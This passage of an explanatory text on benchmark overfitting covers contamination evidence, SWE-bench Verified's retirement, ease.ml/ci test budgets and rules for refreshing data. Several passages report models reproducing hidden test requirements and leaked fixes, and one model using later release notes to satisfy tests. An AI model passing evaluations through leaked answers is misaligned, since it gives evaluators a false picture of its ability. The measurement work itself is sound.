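The researchers take these drops as a sign that the models had overfit to familiar tasks. That is plausible, but the modifications may also have made the tasks harder. The two models lost similar amounts and kept their order, which is what a harder set would produce. Comparing people's success rates on both versions, as with GSM1k, would help separate the two explanations.

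The same researchers found more direct evidence of contamination in what models wrote. Solutions to tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 must pass hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output mentioned requirements that appeared only in those tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the newer model's lists included hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks and the older model's on 6. For a task on harmonising a melody, the newer model gave the exact ranges of all four voices, although the instructions contained none. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be mistaken.

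The researchers also tested four base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not yet to act as assistants. After each model answered a test question, they let it keep writing and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test set. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, complete with their reference solutions, and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1% and 0%.

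When the researchers counted every reproduced example as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment gives a model no credit for leaked examples it could have solved unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for instance, falls from 100% to under 4%, which almost certainly understates its ability. The adjustment also misses examples that a model has memorised but doesn't reproduce. A fresh test set would avoid both problems.

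### SWE-bench Verified: a benchmark its creator gave up

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests are used to check whether the change is correct. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed unsuitable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the reasons.

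One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining 7 had other faults.

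The 59.4% figure applies only to these difficult problems. The 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be others among the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but the page also gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the problems contain errors.

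The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the problems. Gemini recalled one problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it used the project's later release notes to work out a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

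Scores kept rising after OpenAI's decision. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%, and Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum. If that run covered all 500 problems with the original tests, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. Skill at guessing what a project's developers would want could explain some of these passes, but memory of the original fixes is another likely reason.

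Faulty tests can also make scores too high. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests, and found that many were not good enough to merge.

Neither the faulty tests nor the contamination is adaptive overfitting, and comparing validation with test accuracy would probably have missed both. Suppose OpenAI had published 250 of the problems and kept the other 250 private. Both halves would have had the same share of faulty tests, which would have lowered both scores equally. The private half would also have been contaminated, because the fixes were already public on the projects' own pages, so a model could have memorised both halves without creating a gap.

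Problems written after a model's training data ended would expose the contamination, but they would not expose the faulty tests if the new set were written the same way. For example, a model that solves 85% of the 418 other problems and passes half of the 82 faulty ones from memory would score 79.3% on the old set. On a new set with the same share of faulty tests, where it could not rely on memory, it would score 71.1%. The 8.2-point drop correctly measures how much memory contributed, but the new score is still far below the 85% the model achieves on fair tests. Only people who read the problems and check the tests can find that error.

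Even a well-made new set might not show how much of a drop came from models memorising fixes and how much from developers tuning their systems to the benchmark. It would help to compare models whose training data ended before the original fixes became public with models whose training data ended afterwards, and to ask models to recall the fixes. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where models questioned in the same way showed fewer and milder signs of contamination and none reproduced a complete fix. But SWE-bench Pro has different tasks, so the gap between a model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would also reflect differences in difficulty.

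## Rules for deciding when to collect new data

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified only after it had found faulty tests and leaked answers. Before development starts, a team can instead decide when it will collect new data. A team following a gap rule replaces the validation set when the gap has grown by more than noise would explain. A team following a budget rule replaces the test set after a planned number of uses, regardless of the gap.

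A gap rule works for the validation set because the team can compare validation accuracy with test accuracy. The team has no similar check on the test set, so it can limit distributional overfitting only by tracking how often developers get feedback from the test set and how detailed that feedback is. Ease.ml/meter uses a gap rule for the validation set and a feedback rule for the test set.

### What practitioners advise

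In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for people who run machine-learning projects, Ng (2022) recommends getting a fresh validation set if a system does much better on the current one than on the test set. Ng doesn't say how much better, and writes that significance tests are usually not useful for judging interim progress. Skipping them is reasonable for small decisions, such as whether to keep a new feature, because a mistake is easy to undo. But labelling thousands of new examples is expensive, so it is worth first checking whether noise could explain the gap.

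Ng reports that validation sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples are common and says that 10,000 give a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 percentage points. That is true only if the two versions of the model agree on almost every example. If they disagree on 4% of examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points, twice the size of the improvement.

Ng also allows weekly or monthly checks on the test set, as long as they don't influence any decision about the algorithm, including whether to go back to the previous week's version. A strict reading of this condition rules out a gap rule during development, because a new validation set will influence every later version. But a yes-or-no decision about replacing data reveals very little about the test set, and a budget rule can account for it.

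Google's course, which warns that both sets wear out, recommends collecting fresh data but gives no number of uses.

### Ease.ml/ci: a budget for the test set

The pass-or-fail tool ease.ml/ci turns this advice into a calculation. Renggli and colleagues modelled it on continuous integration, the software practice of automatically testing every change to shared code. An integration team sets the requirements and supplies the test set, while a development team submits models:

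1. The integration team writes a condition that each new model must meet. It can refer to the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions on which the two differ. The team also chooses the error tolerance, the failure probability and the number of models to test.
2. A sample-size estimator calculates how many test examples this requires.
3. Whenever a developer submits a model, the tool checks the condition and returns pass or fail.
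4. After the planned number of models, an alarm asks for a new test set. Developers may then use the old one as validation data.

In one of the paper's examples, a new model must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of 1 point. The model passes if the measured improvement is above 3 points and fails if it is below 1 point. Anything in between is uncertain. The integration team chooses in advance whether uncertain cases pass or fail, depending on which mistake would be worse. If uncertain cases fail, a model that is really 2.5 points better will normally be rejected.

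The tool does not use validation accuracy, so it requires a new test set after the planned number of models, even if the gap between validation and test accuracy is zero.

### Three feedback modes

The number of test examples needed depends on what developers learn from each test. In the non-adaptive mode, the tool accepts every model and sends the results to somebody outside the development team. In the fully adaptive mode, developers see whether each model passes or fails. In the hybrid mode, they also see each result, but the first pass triggers the alarm to collect a new test set.

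The table gives the requirements for testing whether each of 32 models exceeds a minimum accuracy, with a failure probability of 0.0001:

| Mode | 5-point tolerance | 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Hybrid | 2,536 per test set | 63,381 per test set |
| Fully adaptive | 6,279 | about 157,000 |

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models reasonable for many of their users. By that standard, full feedback is practical at 5 points but not at 1 point.

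The hybrid mode needs no more examples per set than the non-adaptive mode, even though developers see results. Every earlier result on a test set still in use was a fail, because a pass retires the set. Each submission therefore has only one possible history, so the union bound has to cover 32 models instead of about 4 billion. A pass reveals something about the test set, but no later model is scored on that set.

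In the hybrid mode, each pass uses up a test set. Over 32 submissions at a tolerance of 1 point, this mode needs fewer examples than the fully adaptive mode only if at most one of the first 31 models passes. With one pass it needs two sets, or about 127,000 examples, and with two passes it needs about 190,000. Over 100 submissions, it would still need fewer examples than the fully adaptive mode with four passes. Renggli and colleagues recommend the hybrid mode for conditions that models rarely meet, such as an improvement of 10 points. It can also be reversed for conditions that models rarely fail, so that the first fail triggers the alarm.

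### Labelling only the disagreements

Comparing two models takes more test examples than checking one against a fixed minimum. The basic method estimates each model's accuracy to within half the tolerance, so a comparison with a tolerance of 1 percentage point needs about 642,000 examples for 32 fully adaptive tests. If the condition also requires that the models' predictions differ on at most 10% of examples, Bennett's inequality reduces this to about 67,000 by accounting for the smaller variance of the accuracy difference.

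The tool can reduce the number of labels further by requiring them only for examples on which the old and new models disagree. Only these examples affect the comparison, and finding them requires only the models' predictions. For a tolerance of 1 point and a failure probability of 0.0001, one comparison needs about 21,900 examples, of which at most 10%, or 2,188, need labels. At five seconds per label, labeling takes about three hours per submission.

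The 2,188 labels cover a single comparison. To keep the total failure probability at 0.0001 over 32 submissions, with new examples each time, the team would need almost a million unlabelled examples and about 2,900 labels per submission. If it reused one pool of about 67,000 examples and gave developers pass-or-fail feedback, each submission could require up to 6,700 labels, although some of these examples would already have labels from earlier comparisons.

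Accepting a larger error also reduces the number of labels needed. In an example from slides by Renggli and colleagues, the condition requires a 1-point improvement and at most 10% changed predictions. Checking 32 models against it takes about 41,000 labels with a tolerance of 1.25 points and 11,000 with a tolerance of 2.5 points.

Renggli and colleagues tried the tool on the eight emotion-detection models from SemEval. For seven non-adaptive comparisons with a tolerance of 2 points, the basic method would have needed 44,268 test examples. Because successive models changed at most 10% of their predictions, the 5,509 available examples were enough. The tool kept the seventh model, which scored higher on the test set than the eighth.

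### Scheduled replacement in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks can't easily limit feedback, because anyone can run the published questions any number of times. Some replace questions on a schedule instead. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model benchmark that planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month, and so all of them in about six months. New questions stay private for a month, and the maintainers replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. To limit the cost, they keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and test them on about 200 questions a month.

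The rankings hardly changed over two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions. This is weak evidence that replacing questions leaves rankings intact, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions to reach a total of 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Average scores fell by about 1.2%, which White and colleagues interpret as the benchmark becoming harder. Because they deliberately replace easy tasks, the fall in scores doesn't measure how much contamination or overfitting the updates removed.

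The schedule may also have slipped, at least for public questions. According to the LiveBench (2024) dataset page, the language questions were last changed on 7 April 2025. The maintainers may have newer questions that they haven't published there.

*LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, updates the answers to its questions every day. To keep old results reproducible, it scores each past run against a frozen copy of the data from the day of the run. Questions that repeatedly fail to produce an answer become candidates for removal.

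How long a question set stays useful depends on its purpose. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions on which the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on its leaderboard were in that range. Twenty-two scored above it and 57 below, so progress doesn't explain all of the mismatch. The best model reached 91.6%, but the questions still separated strong models from weak ones. A benchmark meant to rank models could therefore keep these questions longer than one meant to stay at a certain difficulty.

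*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers set out in advance how they will revise or retire a benchmark once the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list further reasons for retirement, including contamination, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. They don't propose numerical thresholds, but they suggest removing leaked or wrongly labelled examples where possible, and retiring the whole benchmark if its basic assumptions no longer hold. They also want every version to have its own identifier, so that nobody compares scores from different question sets by mistake.

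### A worked decision

The team in the earlier example has 2,000 validation examples, 5,000 test examples and a model that is about 85% accurate. It bases its rule on the change in the gap since version 1, which should be more precise than the gap itself. Before development starts, it agrees on the following plan:

1. Developers will submit ten versions. An evaluator who does no development keeps the test set, scores each version on both sets and records which examples it gets right.
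2. The evaluator divides the size of the change in the gap by its standard error. Developers learn only whether the result is below 1 (level 1), from 1 to 1.96 (level 2), from 1.96 to 2.77 (level 3), from 2.77 to 4 (level 4) or above 4 (level 5).
3. At level 4 or 5, development stops while the evaluator looks for other explanations. If there are none, the team replaces the validation set.
4. After ten versions, the team replaces the test set, whatever the levels have been.

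The threshold of 2.77 accounts for nine comparisons with version 1. It keeps the chance of at least one false alarm across all nine to about 5% or less, whereas the usual 1.96 would allow a 5% chance in each comparison.

In this invented run, the share of examples on which a version disagrees with version 1 rises steadily from 3% for version 2 to 9% for version 8. The last two number columns show how large a change noise could plausibly produce, in points:

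| Version | Validation | Test | Gap | Change | Noise limit, one comparison | Noise limit, nine comparisons | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 81.7% | 0.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 82.9% | 82.4% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 83.3% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 84.3% | 83.5% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 6 | 85.6% | 84.2% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2 |
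| 7 | 86.3% | 84.3% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 8 | 86.9% | 84.2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4 |

At version 7, the change would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the team has planned nine, so it applies a stricter limit and continues. The change exceeds that limit at version 8. Since version 5, validation accuracy has risen by 1.9 points and test accuracy by only 0.2.

The evaluator first scores version 1 again with the current code. If any example's result differs from the stored one, the scoring has changed, and the team should fix that before labeling anything.

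The next check is for contamination. If the training data for the later versions include copies of validation examples, the team should remove them and retrain. The evaluator should also search for copies of test examples, especially if a negative change triggered the alarm.

Distribution shift is harder to rule out. The evaluator can confirm that nobody has added or relabelled examples, but the two sets may have come from different populations from the start. As Ng points out, the test set may then be harder, or just different, so that changes which help on the validation set don't help on the test set. A harder test set would normally produce a gap from version 1, but a different one could produce a gap that grows as developers adapt to features of the validation population. If the gap grows mainly on examples from one type of customer or one period, distribution shift becomes a more likely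 explanation, and more validation data from the old source wouldn't help.

If these checks find nothing, the team labels 2,000 new validation examples from the same population as the test set. It shouldn't simply add them to the old ones. If the old set overstates accuracy by 2.4 points, the combined set would still overstate it by 1.2, which would usually stay below the alarm threshold.

The team can also use the new examples to check whether overfitting caused the gap. If version 8 overfit the old validation set, it should score about 84% on the new one. If it still scores about 87%, the gap probably comes from something about the test set or how the team scores it. With 2,000 examples, the standard error is 0.8 points, which is small enough to distinguish these cases.

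The team then scores all eight saved versions on the new validation set and continues from the best. Version 7 scored 0.1 points higher than version 8 on the test set, but the evaluator shouldn't use this to choose between them. The difference is well within noise, and choosing this way would mean using the test set for development.

### What to do with a 4.5-point guarantee

The formula from Hubis and colleagues guarantees only that test accuracy is within about 4.5 points of population accuracy after ten rounds of five-level feedback on 5,000 test examples, with δ = 0.05. Version 8's population accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 79.7% to 88.7%. Its test accuracy is 2.5 points higher than version 1's, which is too small a gain for the guarantee to confirm that version 8 is better.

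The 4.5 points are a worst-case limit. If the levels had not influenced the versions, the ordinary 95% margin for version 8 would be about 1 point. The real error is probably closer to that, because researchers have found little overfitting on Kaggle and ImageNet. For everyday development, the team can reasonably use the ordinary margin and treat the ten-version budget as a precaution.

It needs the guarantee when a mistake would be costly. Suppose a customer requires 80% accuracy. Version 8 scored 84.2%, but the guaranteed minimum is 79.7%, just too low. The team can get a better guarantee from the same number of examples by giving developers less feedback:

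| Feedback from 5,000 test examples | Guaranteed to within |
|---|---|
| One version, scored once | 1.9 points |
| Ten versions, no feedback until the end | 2.4 points |
| Ten versions, no message until an alarm, which retires the test set | 2.4 points |
| Ten versions, highest of five levels so far | 3.4 points |
| Ten versions, one of five levels each time | 4.5 points |
| Ten versions, one of five levels for each of four markets | 8.3 points |

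The third row applies the hybrid mode of ease.ml/ci to the gap. Developers get no feedback until the change reaches level 4, so only one history is possible before the alarm. The guaranteed minimum for version 8 is then 81.8%, which meets the requirement.

This plan could also save 2,000 labels. When the alarm goes off, the old test set becomes the new validation set, and the team labels 5,000 new test examples. Under the original plan, the team would label 2,000 validation examples after version 8 and 5,000 test examples after version 10. But developers would get no early warning at version 7, and frequent alarms would use up many test sets.

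The last row shows the drawback of detailed feedback. Ng gives the example of an app with separate accuracy figures for the US, China, India and other countries, and recommends combining them into one number so that developers can rank models quickly. A single number also protects the test set, because reporting one of five levels for each of four markets allows 625 different messages per round. Allouah and Duchi found a similar problem on public benchmarks that report many scores.

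The team can also hold back new examples until the end and score only the final version on them. With 5,000 examples, the guarantee is 1.9 points, no matter how much feedback the team got from the earlier test set. AIRA2 and the 2025 ARC Prize kept separate data for the final choice or the final ranking.

### When new data are scarce

If unlabelled examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, a team comparing two versions of a model can label only the examples on which the two disagree. Suppose they give different answers on 4% of 5,000 new examples. Labelling those 200 measures the difference in accuracy with a standard error of at most 0.28 points, as precisely as labelling all 5,000. This is enough to choose between the versions, but it doesn't show how accurate either one is, so the team can't use it to calculate the gap between validation and test accuracy.

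The team could also spread data collection out over time, as LiveBench does. Each month, the team could replace a sixth of its test set, about 833 examples, and move the replaced examples to the validation set. The difference between a version's accuracy on the newest sixth and its accuracy on the rest would directly estimate distributional overfitting. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so a single month's comparison would detect only an effect of nearly 3 points or more.

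Rare diseases or faults may not provide enough cases for a gap rule with a useful threshold. A hospital with 200 cases a year, for example, has too few. It would do better to compare versions by cross-validation on older cases, then test the chosen version once on each year's new cases. Those cases can then join the development data. The reproduction check for research agents could also warn of large gaps.

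### When the population changes

A budget based only on the number of uses fails if the population changes. A test set used only twice can be out of date after a year, so the team should also set an age limit. In Ng's example, a team builds a cat-recognition app using pictures of adult cats, but users upload many more kittens than expected. The team should update both the validation and test sets, because replacing only one would create an accuracy gap unrelated to overfitting.

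Ease.ml/ci doesn't detect such changes. Renggli and colleagues suggest monitoring them by keeping one model fixed and scoring it on a series of new test sets, the reverse of the usual procedure. Keeping version 1 for this purpose can help a team distinguish a changing population from overfitting.

Suppose the team labels 5,000 recent examples, on which version 1 scores 79.5% and version 8 scores 82.1%. Both have lost about 2 points compared with the old test set, so the population has probably become harder. If version 1 instead scores 81.6% and version 8 scores 82.4%, version 8's lead has shrunk from 2.5 points to 0.8. With 9% disagreement, the standard error of that change is about 0.6 points, so the change is unlikely to be noise. Version 8 could have overfit to the old test set, or the population could have changed in a way that affects version 8 more than version 1. For example, version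 8 might rely on a feature that has become less useful.

*FutureBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle evidence that conflicts with what they know, recommends a similar comparison for public benchmarks. Its maintainers plan to add questions about more recent events. They advise testing each model on both the new questions and a fixed set of old ones, and reporting the two results separately, because new questions differ in difficulty as well as date.
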